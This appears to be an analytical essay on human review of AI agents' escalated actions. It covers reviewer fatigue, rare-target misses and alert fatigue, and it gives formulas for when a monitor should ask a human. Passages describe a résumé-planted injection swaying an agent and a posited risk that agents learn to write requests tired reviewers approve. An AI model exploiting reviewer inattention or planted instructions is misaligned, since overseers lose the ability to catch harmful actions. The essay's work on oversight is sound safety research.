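People also miss things more often because those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The rarer tools were no harder to see, but people had learned that the answer was usually "nothing there" and gave that answer more readily.

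Rest doesn't address this, because a rested reviewer still has good reason to expect the next request to be harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested several remedies in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). With one of them, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts in which targets were common and they learned immediately whether they were right. They also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made them readier to say "yes" rather than better at seeing targets.

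A company could do something similar by planting fake dangerous commands among the real requests. If one real request in a thousand is harmful, adding about nine fakes per thousand would raise the share of dangerous commands to 1%. Raising it to 10% would take about 110 fakes, so about a tenth of reviewers' decisions would be on tests. Reviewers might also start to assume that a real dangerous command is another test, though they should reject it either way.

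The effect of a reminder may not last long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked through six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic tests missed, and in two others it had a fault that made the tests fail. People fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

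Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. The gap was still statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the tasks, but I wouldn't design a schedule of planted commands around it. If the effect really vanishes after one uneventful task, planted commands would have to be so frequent that they took up much of the attention they were meant to protect.

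### False alarms

The rarity of harmful actions causes a further problem when a monitor chooses what the reviewer sees. Each request for approval acts as an alarm, and most of these alarms can be false even if the monitor performs well. Suppose a monitor escalates 95% of harmful actions and only 2% of harmless ones. If one action in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 actions it escalates 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its alarms are false.

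In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten people responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. That makes some sense if every response takes attention away from other work, but it's a bad policy when a missed alarm is much worse than a needless check. If alarms were true 5% of the time, someone who responded at that rate would ignore nearly all of them, including nearly all the real ones.

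Hospitals have struggled with the same problem for years because their software warns doctors about drug interactions, overdue tests and much else. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient encounter. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But the study found no sign that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time, or that a heavy workload by itself affected acceptance.

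This was an observational study, and patients who trigger many reminders differ from those who trigger few. Still, the results suggest that uninformative alerts did more harm than tiredness. If so, the remedy is to remove alerts that are usually wrong or that tell clinicians what they already know, since giving clinicians a break or redesigning the display wouldn't make those alerts more worth reading.

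To raise fewer false alarms, an AI agent's monitor must allow more harmless actions without asking a human. Raising the threshold for asking does that, but it also lets more harmful actions through without review. Only a monitor that better distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful actions.

### Trusting the software

A reviewer may also relax because the software is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People carried out several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected problems. Occasionally the system failed to act, and people were supposed to notice. They noticed about a third of the failures when the system's reliability was constant, about four in five when its reliability kept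 changing, and nearly all of them when they had only the gauges to watch.

The last result is the most relevant to escalation, since a developer reviewing an agent's actions is usually doing something else as well. The participants were able to detect the failures, but they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. A company wouldn't make a monitor erratic on purpose to keep reviewers alert, but it could assign the reviewing to someone with no other job.

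With language-model agents, people rely on signs of success that can be misleading. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) skimmed the agent's output, used its plan as a guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults, even though the instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure is a weak safeguard.

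The participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. Between the two halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Learning about their own mistakes might explain the improvement, but so could practice. Reviewers of an agent's commands rarely get such feedback, because a harmful command may do no visible damage for weeks.

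An agent that an attacker has compromised can exploit its user's trust. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with such an agent. In one task, people chose between job candidates after a hidden note in one résumé had swayed the agent's advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were often easier to fool, apparently because they focused on how the agent worked and overlooked what it produced. Security warnings often increased people's trust, because a system that warns about risks looks honest. The warnings that worked interrupted people and made the suspicious detail easy to check.

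Some of the damage may be slower and harder to undo. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who hand over their work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to check it. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest interventions and the least practice. Their paper is a review and an argument, not an experiment. If they are right, even a rested and attentive reviewer could get worse at checking the agent's work from year to year, and would need regular practice doing the work without the agent.

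### Remedies that get in each other's way

Having the monitor filter out harmless actions should reduce tiredness, repetition and the effect of rarity, because reviewers see fewer requests and a larger share of them are harmful. In the example with 100,000 actions, the filter cuts the number of requests to about 2,100 and raises the harmful share from 0.1% to 4.5%. But filtering also gives reviewers a new reason to relax, because they may assume that a system that handles most actions correctly has already vetted the rest.

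Yan's experiment included a version of this. One group was asked to approve all 18 actions. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the required actions and left ten for the person, including all seven unauthorised ones. This raised the unauthorised share of the requests from 39% to 70%. People in the second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the first, perhaps because more of the requests were questionable. Yet they approved 46% of the unauthorised actions, while the first group approved 40%.

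The difference is small enough to be chance, and a session of a few minutes is too short for most kinds of fatigue to develop, so filtering may help much more over a full working day. But the result is a reason not to assume that people will scrutinise requests more closely as soon as they receive fewer. People who wrote their own rules in advance did even worse. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, and then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions it asked about. Yan interprets this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. Some of these people may also have felt that they had already done the careful part by setting the rules.

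Rotating reviewers has a similar drawback. It provides the rest that Mackworth's volunteers needed, but a new reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for or what the agent did an hour ago. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed that context to catch the harmful requests. A log can supply it but takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log and 33 with the rearranged version.

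Someone with 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes reviewing them with the rearranged version, compared with 27 minutes with the short description. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so nobody knows whether they would still be reading the evidence by the hundredth.

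## Putting a fallible reviewer into the calculation

If the reviewer were always right, the only loss from escalating an action would be c, the direct loss from asking. A real reviewer sometimes approves a harmful action or rejects a harmless one, so the formula needs a term for each kind of mistake.

Suppose an action is harmful with probability q. A reviewer with hit rate h approves a harmful action with probability 1 − h, and the loss is then L. The same reviewer rejects a harmless action with probability f, the false rejection rate, and the loss is then B. The expected loss from escalating is therefore:

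c + q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fB

Allowing the action still has an expected loss of qL, and blocking it (1 − q)B. Escalating beats allowing when c + q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fB is less than qL. Subtracting q(1 − h)L from both sides leaves:

c + (1 − q)fB < qhL

The left side is the bother of asking plus the harmless work that the reviewer stops by mistake. The right side is the harm that the reviewer prevents. Solving for q gives the lower threshold:

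q > (c + fB) / (hL + fB)

The comparison with blocking gives the upper one:

q < [(1 − f)B − c] / [(1 − h)L + (1 − f)B]

If h is 1 and f is 0, these become the old thresholds of c/L and 1 − c/B.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived the same pair of thresholds for imperfect medical tests. In the medical case, h is the share of sick patients who test positive and f is the share of healthy patients who do. Treating without a test corresponds to blocking, and withholding treatment corresponds to allowing.

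### How narrow the band becomes

The earlier example used L = 1000, B = 20 and c = 1, which gave a band from 0.001 to 0.95. For h, the best available figure is the 13.6% from Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command. Anthropic gave no false rejection rate for those testers, so f = 0.03 is a stand-in based on the 3% of all permission requests that Claude Code's users reject. Nearly all of those requests are harmless, so 3% should be close to the users' false rejection rate, but the testers' rate may have differed. The losses are also illustrative, so the resulting thresholds are not meant for use in a real monitor.

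With these numbers, the lower threshold is 1.6/136.6, or about 0.012, and the upper one is 18.4/883.4, or about 0.021. The table shows the band for other hit rates. The last column shows the most that asking can reduce expected loss compared with the better of allowing and blocking. This maximum occurs at q ≈ 0.02, where allowing and blocking each have an expected loss of 19.6.

| Hit rate (h) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Most that asking can save |
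|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.95 | 18.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0018 | 0.15 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0032 | 0.035 | 8.2 |
| 0.136 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | None | None | Nothing |

The upper threshold moves furthest. I think this would surprise most designers, because an action with a 50% chance of being harmful seems like one a person should review. With a perfect reviewer, escalating such an action loses 1. With h = 0.136, the reviewer approves 86% of harmful actions, so escalating it has an expected loss of 433, compared with 10 for blocking it.

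At h = 0.05, roughly the rate among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, asking is never the best option. The formulas give a lower threshold of 0.032 and an upper threshold of 0.019, so the band is empty. The monitor should allow the action if q is below about 0.02 and block it otherwise.

There is a simple condition for asking to be the best option at any q at all:

h − f > c/L + c/B

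In the example the right side is 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051, so h has to be above 0.081. Raising L barely changes this, because it also strengthens the case for blocking. If a harmful action were ten times as bad, h would still have to be above 0.080. Greater potential harm is therefore a bad reason to ask a poor reviewer. A large B is a better reason. If wrongly blocking an action lost 200 instead of 20, even a reviewer with h = 0.05 would be worth asking when q was between about 0.13 and 0.17.

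### Why the difference between h and f matters

A reviewer who rejects harmful and harmless actions equally often is worth nothing at any price. If h = f, the expected loss from escalating is:

c + (1 − h) · qL + h · (1 − q)B

This is c plus a weighted average of the losses from allowing and from blocking. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two losses, so the monitor does at least as well by picking the better option itself, even if c is zero. It could get the same results by tossing a coin weighted to land on "reject" with probability h.

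A reviewer who rejects harmful and harmless actions at the same rate doesn't help tell them apart. This is true of someone who approves everything, and of someone who rejects everything, even though the second catches every harmful action. It would also be true of Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6% of harmful commands, if they rejected 13.6% of harmless ones too.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that the most a medical test can be worth is an amount proportional to h − f, minus the test's cost. It also works out when a second test is worth adding, assuming the two tests err independently. Suppose a second reviewer like Anthropic's testers checks everything the first one approves, and either can reject it. Then h rises to 0.25 and f to 0.06, and the most that asking can save rises from 1.1 to 1.8, even though asking takes nearly twice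 as much attention.

If the second reviewer always made the same mistakes as the first, the maximum saving would instead fall to 0.1. Shared mistakes are a real concern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which two people searched the same images for rare targets, and when one missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Two developers reading the same innocent-looking command would probably also make many of the same mistakes.

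Giving one reviewer better information looks more promising. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had h = 0.45 and f = 0.08 with a short description of each action, and h = 0.76 and f = 0.14 with a statement of its overall consequence. The statement took about twice as long to review. If c is 1 for the description and 2 for the statement, the most that asking can save rises from 6.3 to 10.2. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so both hit rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work.

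Both h and f vary with the type of action. In the browser game that scalex.dev reports on, players blocked 59% of harmless requests to fetch software packages from a company's internal server and 43% of harmless requests to stop a program occupying a network port. If f were 0.45, a reviewer who caught half of all harmful actions would not be worth asking in the example above. A designer with enough data should therefore calculate a separate band for each type of action.

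### Mistakes and disagreements

The formula counts every rejection of a harmless action as a loss of B. But rejecting a harmless action isn't a mistake when the user wants something done differently, and a monitor can't determine the right answer without information about what the user wants.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, studied how much people differ in what they allow. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants read short scenarios in which they were training a personal assistant that could pass their data to other software, such as a travel-booking tool. For each item of data, they chose whether the assistant should share it, and whether it should do the same in future or ask again next time.

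People split almost evenly on whether to share account credentials and employment details. Their answers had a standard deviation of 0.498, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a yes-or-no choice. Nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history.

The researchers then used a language model to predict each person's choices. Given the person's background and attitudes but none of their past decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Always guessing "share" would have done slightly better, because 69% of the choices in the data were to share. Adding the person's decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised the accuracy to 77.7%, and adding their full history of 4 to 16 tasks raised it to 85.1%.

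For preferences, then, a few past answers can replace many questions. But even with the full history, the model would have shared about 15% of the items that people had said never to share. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time, but those were only about a quarter of all requests. The researchers also left out every choice where the person wanted the assistant to ask again, and those were presumably harder to predict.

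People may disagree about safety as well, though the evidence for this is weaker. Turan had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the 125 deliberately difficult coding actions described earlier. The three reviewers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), and the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47).

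None of these reviewers was a person. Turan also gave them different attitudes to risk, so the score partly measures how different the instructions were. Quoting 0.52 as the rate at which developers agree would be a mistake.

The labels still show how much h depends on whose standard a designer uses. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Suppose a reviewer shares the pragmatic standard and rejects all 38 actions it counts as unsafe. The cautious standard counts 80 actions as unsafe, so by that standard the reviewer's hit rate is at most 38/80, or 48%, even with no lapses of attention. A reviewer who rejected all 80 would have a false rejection rate of at least 42/87, also 48%, by the pragmatic standard.

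One way to tell a mistake from a legitimate difference is to ask whether the reviewer would change their answer if they knew the relevant facts. In the data-access study, participants agreed to share data that the task didn't need 78% of the time when they believed the task needed it, but only 38% of the time when they realised it didn't. This suggests that much of the unneeded sharing was a mistake by the participants' own standards. But if someone knows exactly what a tax program does with their Social Security number and still won't share it, their refusal is a choice and shouldn't count as an error.

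Sometimes people have the same values but different circumstances. In the browser game, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays the settings file for a developer's command line. Approving it is a mistake for developers who keep passwords for online services in that file, but reasonable for those who keep nothing secret there.

### Whose standard to use

I think a designer should measure h against the standard of the people who would bear the loss. If an action would use the reviewer's own data or delete the reviewer's own files, that standard is the reviewer's informed judgement. If it would delete branches that a whole team uses, the team's standard applies, because a reviewer isn't entitled to treat indifference to colleagues' unfinished work as a personal preference.

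The monitor's estimates of q and L have to use the same standard. Suppose q is the probability of a disaster, but the test for h counts any breach of company policy as harmful. If reviewers catch disasters and trivial breaches at different rates, multiplying q by 1 − h gives a meaningless number.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends a way to set the standard for past actions. Assessors judge each case with enough time and resources, and the organisation compares their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. If a reviewer's hurried answer differs from the assessors' answer, it was probably a mistake. If the assessors still disagree with each other, they probably disagree about policy, and someone with the authority to settle the question has to do so before anyone can calculate h.

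It's safest to write down what counts as correct before the test starts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent's work and found that their ideas of correctness were subjective and changed. In one of the studies, a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so neither speed nor confidence can be used in place of h.

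### Measuring h with planted requests

A company can measure h the way Anthropic did, by planting dangerous requests that never run and counting how many the reviewers reject.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests planting requests with an ambiguous scope as well as plainly prohibited ones, and recording decision time and workload along with correct rejections. Reid and colleagues would also replay near misses from real work. The company needs to measure f as well, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Measuring it requires either harmless requests that look alarming or a careful check of the real requests that reviewers rejected.

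The hit rate doesn't show whether the reviewer catches anything that the monitor would miss. A reviewer with h = 0.5 adds no protection if the monitor would have blocked all the same actions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people at these companies review only some of the cases that AI monitors flag, so a dangerous action that the monitors miss may never reach a person. To find out what the whole system misses, a company would have to plant some tests before the monitor as well as in the reviewer's queue.

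Measuring h for one person takes many tests. In the example, asking is worthwhile only if h is above 0.081. If the true value is 0.136, the company needs about 150 planted requests to be reasonably sure that h is above 0.081. At one request per working day, the testing takes about seven months, and the reviewer's habits may have changed by then.

Testing 150 people once each takes a day, but it gives only their average catch rate. An average of 13.6% could mean that every reviewer catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that a seventh of the reviewers catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, the company should send its requests to the reviewers who catch the dangerous commands.

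At c = 1, 150 tests directly lose 150, much less than one harmful action does. Their side effects are a bigger problem. Mitchell and colleagues support planting known errors and using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge people's performance. People may also start trying to raise their score instead of doing the job well.

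Many airport security checkpoints have long tested screeners by projecting pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who miss too many of these pictures to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the planted images from one airport, where screeners detected 88% of them on average. The raters judged that 34% of the images had visual flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

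If screeners recognise some of the tests as tests, the measured hit rate will be too high. The airport's figure can't be far off for this reason, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. Planted commands could be much easier to recognise as tests. A request to wipe a server while the agent is changing the colour of a button is about as unrealistic as the image of the gun on the purse. A better test takes a command that the agent really proposed and changes the detail that makes it safe.

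Frequent tests also change how the reviewer responds. Chen and Howe ran two laboratory experiments modelled on breast screening, in which young adults searched images for rare targets. In one condition, two people checked each image. In the other, one person did, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, raising the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the added images and received feedback on them. In the second experiment, which used more realistic targets, participants in the condition with added images found more of the targets in the original images but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without was about the same in both conditions.

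In the first experiment, people also took longer to decide that an image contained no target, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5, so frequent tests can raise h, f and c together. Ignoring the extra time, the change is worthwhile if the rise in h divided by the rise in f is greater than (1 − q)B/(qL). With the example's losses, this threshold is about 1 when q is 0.02 and about 10 when q is 0.002. Making reviewers more willing to refuse therefore helps with suspicious requests but can easily do more harm than good with routine ones.

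People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a hit rate h measured during a week of frequent tests will also be too high for a reviewer who goes back to seeing almost only harmless requests. A company should measure h at the rate of testing it intends to keep up.

In some of the experiments discussed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), rarity had this effect only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. It may therefore be wise to tell reviewers how they did on planted requests, but not to tell them they were right every time they approve a harmless one.

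### Learning from careless approvals

Since reviewers answer requests all day, it's tempting to use their answers to train the monitor. Suppose the monitor has escalated 10,000 actions, of which 200 were harmful, to reviewers with h = 0.136 and f = 0.03. On average, their answers would look like this:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 173 | 27 |
| Harmless actions | 9,506 | 294 |

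If a monitor is trained on these answers as though they were correct, its training data will include 173 harmful actions labeled safe, and about 92% of the actions labeled dangerous will be harmless.

An approval from these reviewers lowers the probability that an action was harmful only slightly, from 2% to about 1.8%. A rejection raises it to 8.5%, but rejections are rare.

Requiring several approvals doesn't help much. These reviewers approve harmful commands 86.4% of the time, so if each decision is independent, a command that is always harmful has a 48% chance of getting five approvals in a row. An agent that stops asking about any type of command with an approval rate above 85% would also eventually run this one without asking.

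In principle, the designer could correct for the carelessness. If r is the share of a certain type of action that reviewers reject, then r = f + q(h − f), and so:

q = (r − f) / (h − f)

With these reviewers, h − f is 0.106, so any error in r becomes more than nine times as large in q. Suppose reviewers reject 4% of some type of command. If the true f for that type is 3%, q is 0.094 and the monitor should block it, but if f is 4%, q is 0 and the monitor should allow it. Few companies could measure f that precisely for every type of command. When h = f, the reviewers' answers contain no information about harm, and the formula divides by zero.

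Past decisions are safer as evidence of what people want, but they still include mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' data-access study, 97% of participants shared at least one item the task didn't need. A model that copied their choices perfectly would overshare in the same way.

Errors of this kind can also be hard to detect. Once the monitor has learned to allow a type of action, it stops asking about it, so no reviewer gets another chance to reject it. If the agent's developers train it on approvals too, the agent may learn to write requests that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen. If requests are approved more often when their summaries are confident and easy to skim, training makes the summaries more so, and reviewers then check even less. They offer this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

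The proposed remedy is to check approvals against independent measures of review quality. For a monitor, that could mean giving a random sample of actions to assessors who have time to investigate them, and training the monitor on their judgments. The sample has to include actions that the monitor allowed without asking, since nobody else will have looked at them.

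## When each request changes the next answer

The formulas so far use the same hit rate for a reviewer's hundredth answer as for the first. But Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. If answering requests caused even part of that decline, asking about a routine command now makes a dangerous one more likely to get through later. The direct cost c doesn't include this loss, because it covers only the time and disturbance of the request itself.

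### What asking now takes from later

Let the load n be the number of requests the reviewer has already handled in the session, and let h(n) be the hit rate at that load. Let V(n) be the most that escalations can be expected to save during the rest of the session, starting from load n.

Suppose the next action is harmful with probability q, and the monitor would allow it if there were no reviewer. If the monitor allows it, the load stays at n and later escalations are worth V(n). If the monitor escalates it, the reviewer saves q·h(n)·L − (1 − q)fB − c on this action, the load rises to n + 1, and later escalations are worth V(n + 1). The monitor should therefore escalate only if:

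q·h(n)·L − (1 − q)fB − c > V(n) − V(n + 1)

The left side is the net saving from the request, as before. The right side is the shadow price of attention, which is the value that later escalations lose because the monitor asked now. Economists use "shadow price" for what one more unit of a limited resource is worth when nobody buys or sells it.

For an action that the monitor would otherwise block, the left side becomes (1 − q)(1 − f)B − q(1 − h(n))L − c, and the right side is the same.

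V can be computed backward from the end of the session. After the last action, no actions remain to review, so V is zero and the monitor should ask about the last action whenever the left side is positive. This gives the value of having a reviewer for the last action at each possible load, which determines the right decision for the action before it, and so on back to the start. V therefore also depends on how many actions remain, though the notation omits this. If h and f are the same at every load, V(n) equals V(n + 1), so the shadow price is zero and the rule reduces to the earlier one.

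The false rejection rate may also change with load. A tired reviewer who starts approving requests without reading them will reject fewer harmful actions, but also fewer harmless ones.

### A session of 100 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten risky ones with q = 0.05 and ninety routine ones with q = 0.001. On average, 10 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.59 of them are harmful. Assume that h falls linearly from 0.17 to 0.05 over the first 50 requests and then stays at 0.05. The endpoints come from Anthropic's test, but the straight line between them is a guess.

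If the monitor asks only about the ten risky actions, h averages 0.159 and the reviewer catches about 0.080 harmful actions. If it asks about all 100 in random order, h averages 0.081 and the reviewer catches about 0.048, which is 40% fewer even though the monitor asks ten times as often. If h were fixed at 0.17, asking about everything would catch more, 0.100 compared with 0.085.

To turn these into losses, let L = 10,000, B = 1,000 and c = 1, and suppose the reviewer never rejects a harmless action. (With B = 20, as in the earlier example, the monitor should block the ten risky actions.) The first routine request saves 0.001 × 0.17 × 10,000 = 1.7, or 0.7 after subtracting c. But each request also lowers h by 0.0024, which adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.0024 × 10,000 = 1.2 on every risky action still to come. With all ten ahead, the shadow price is about 12, compared with the 0.7 saved.

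A monitor could also track h(n) but ignore how each request affects later answers, asking whenever a request saves more than c at that moment. It would ask about every action until the reviewer had handled 30 requests, and after that only about risky actions.

| Policy | Average number of requests | Harmful actions caught | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 100 | 0.048 | 376 |
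| Ask whenever the request saves more than c now | 37 | 0.056 | 519 |
| Ask about the ten risky actions | 10 | 0.080 | 786 |

The full rule saves only about 2 more than the policy in the last row, because once the tenth risky action has passed, the monitor can also ask about some of the remaining routine actions.

Even the best of these policies lets through 86% of the harmful actions, and a reviewer who never tired and saw every action would still let through 83%. Choosing carefully which actions to ask about can't make up for a reviewer who misses most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. If the starting hit rate were 0.45, as it was for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a short description of each action, and fell at the same speed, the ten requests would catch 0.22. That gain is much larger than any from changing which actions the monitor asks about.

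The decline in h also doesn't by itself make extra requests harmful. If all 100 actions had the same q, each further request would increase the number caught, however tired the reviewer was. Extra requests can reduce the number caught only when they cover less risky actions than the requests they displace, so if a monitor can't distinguish risky actions from routine ones, rationing requests saves only time.

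### How airlines price the last seat

Airlines have used the same rule for decades. An airline that sells a cheap ticket today may have to turn away a business traveller next week. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) defines the "bid price" of a seat as the expected revenue the airline loses by having one seat fewer, given how many seats and how much time remain. The airline should accept a booking only if the fare exceeds the bid price. With the same number of empty seats, the bid price is higher further from departure, because more high-paying passengers may still book. Each sale raises the bid price and passing time lowers it, so it often stays fairly stable.

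A reviewer's answers get worse as requests accumulate, unlike a seat, which is worth as much to the last passenger as to the first. Once the reviewer in the example has handled 50 requests, h can't fall any further, so the shadow price drops to zero. The rule then counts only c against asking an exhausted reviewer, though the answers are worth little too.

Computing the price is easy for one reviewer. A session of 100 actions has only about 5,000 combinations of load and position in the sequence, and a laptop can work backwards through them almost instantly. *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization* (2026) gives the example of a network with ten resources, such as flights, each with 100 units to sell over 1,000 time steps. That has about 10²³ combinations, far too many to work through. A company with ten reviewers, each with their own load, would face a similar problem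 and have to approximate the price.

The loss from using a person's attention also depends on which other tasks are waiting for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* calculates a "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra loss when two tasks share one person instead of having one each. Suppose two agents are stuck until the same person answers, and each period of delay loses 4 on one task and 1 on the other. If the person is available half the time and answers the more urgent task first, the other task waits two extra periods on average. It loses 1 in each, so the pairwise price is 2.

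Deciding which task a person should answer first is harder when agents can also look for answers themselves. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in old records. Task B's agent has only a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task joins the queue and its agent has no chance of finding the answer, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to answer the third. The paper proves that no score computed from each task separately always gives the right order. A policy that added up scores for each pair of tasks came within 0.07% of the best possible result, averaged over 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks.

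These prices measure only delay, so the hundredth answer arrives later than the first but is no worse.

### A limit on each reviewer's workload

Machine learning researchers have studied a problem similar to escalation, called "learning to defer", in which software decides whether to classify a case itself or pass it to a person. Most of that work assumes the person has a fixed error rate and unlimited time.

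*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each person can take. Its system, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate whether a case is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each fraud analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once to minimise the expected loss from mistakes without exceeding anyone's limit.

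DeCCaF was tested on fraud alerts for bank account applications, with a classifier and nine simulated analysts each handling about a tenth of the cases. In the main setting, a missed fraud was about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Across six settings, DeCCaF reduced the loss from mistakes by 8.4% on average. In the setting where a missed fraud counted five times as heavily as in the main one, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

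The simulated analysts' accuracy depended on the case but not on how many cases they had already handled. Attention still has a shadow price in this model, but only because each analyst can take a limited number of alerts, so an alert that fills the last slot keeps another out. In the session of 100 actions, a monitor limited to ten requests would ask about the same ten risky actions as one using the full rule. But it would be assuming that the tenth answer is as good as the first and that an eleventh is impossible, so its performance depends on setting the limit correctly.

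DeCCaF also assigns cases only after the whole batch has arrived. This works for fraud alerts that can wait until the end of the day. A monitor usually has to decide about one action before the agent proposes the next, so it must estimate how many risky actions are still to come. If it estimates ten and thirty arrive, it will have set its threshold for asking a human too low.

Alves and colleagues also point out that if the software sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record gets worse even though their skill hasn't changed. They suggest occasionally giving everyone randomly selected cases, which makes records comparable and provides new data in case people change. A company that measures h only on the requests its monitor finds most doubtful has the same problem whenever it adjusts the monitor.

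### Software that keeps track of a tiring expert

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as dependent on their workload. Its system, FALCON, decides whether software or a person should classify each image, based on the image and how many cases the person has already been given.

The person's accuracy w follows a curve with two parts. It first improves as the person warms up:

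w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (n/n₁)², up to load n₁

It then declines along an S-shaped curve:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − n₂)]), beyond n₁

Here w₀, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy, n₂ is the load at which accuracy falls fastest, and k controls how abruptly it falls. In one of the researchers' examples, scaled to a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten cases, falls fastest around the 75th, and levels off near 70%.

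FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible over the whole session, so it can learn to save the person for later cases. It also has to keep the person's share of the cases between two limits. During training, it subtracts a penalty λ for using the person too much and repeatedly updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

J is the share of cases the person gets, d is the upper limit, and α is the size of each adjustment. The penalty grows while the person has too many cases and shrinks when they have room for more. A second penalty grows when the person has too few. Both penalties are also shadow prices, but they apply to the overall budget. FALCON accounts for fatigue separately, by estimating how many later cases it will get right at each workload.

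On four image sets, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over every division of the work from all-human to all-software. On one image set, with every system trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead over the best alternative grew from 0.8 points when people stayed accurate to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. The shadow-price rule predicts this, since the price is close to zero when h barely changes.

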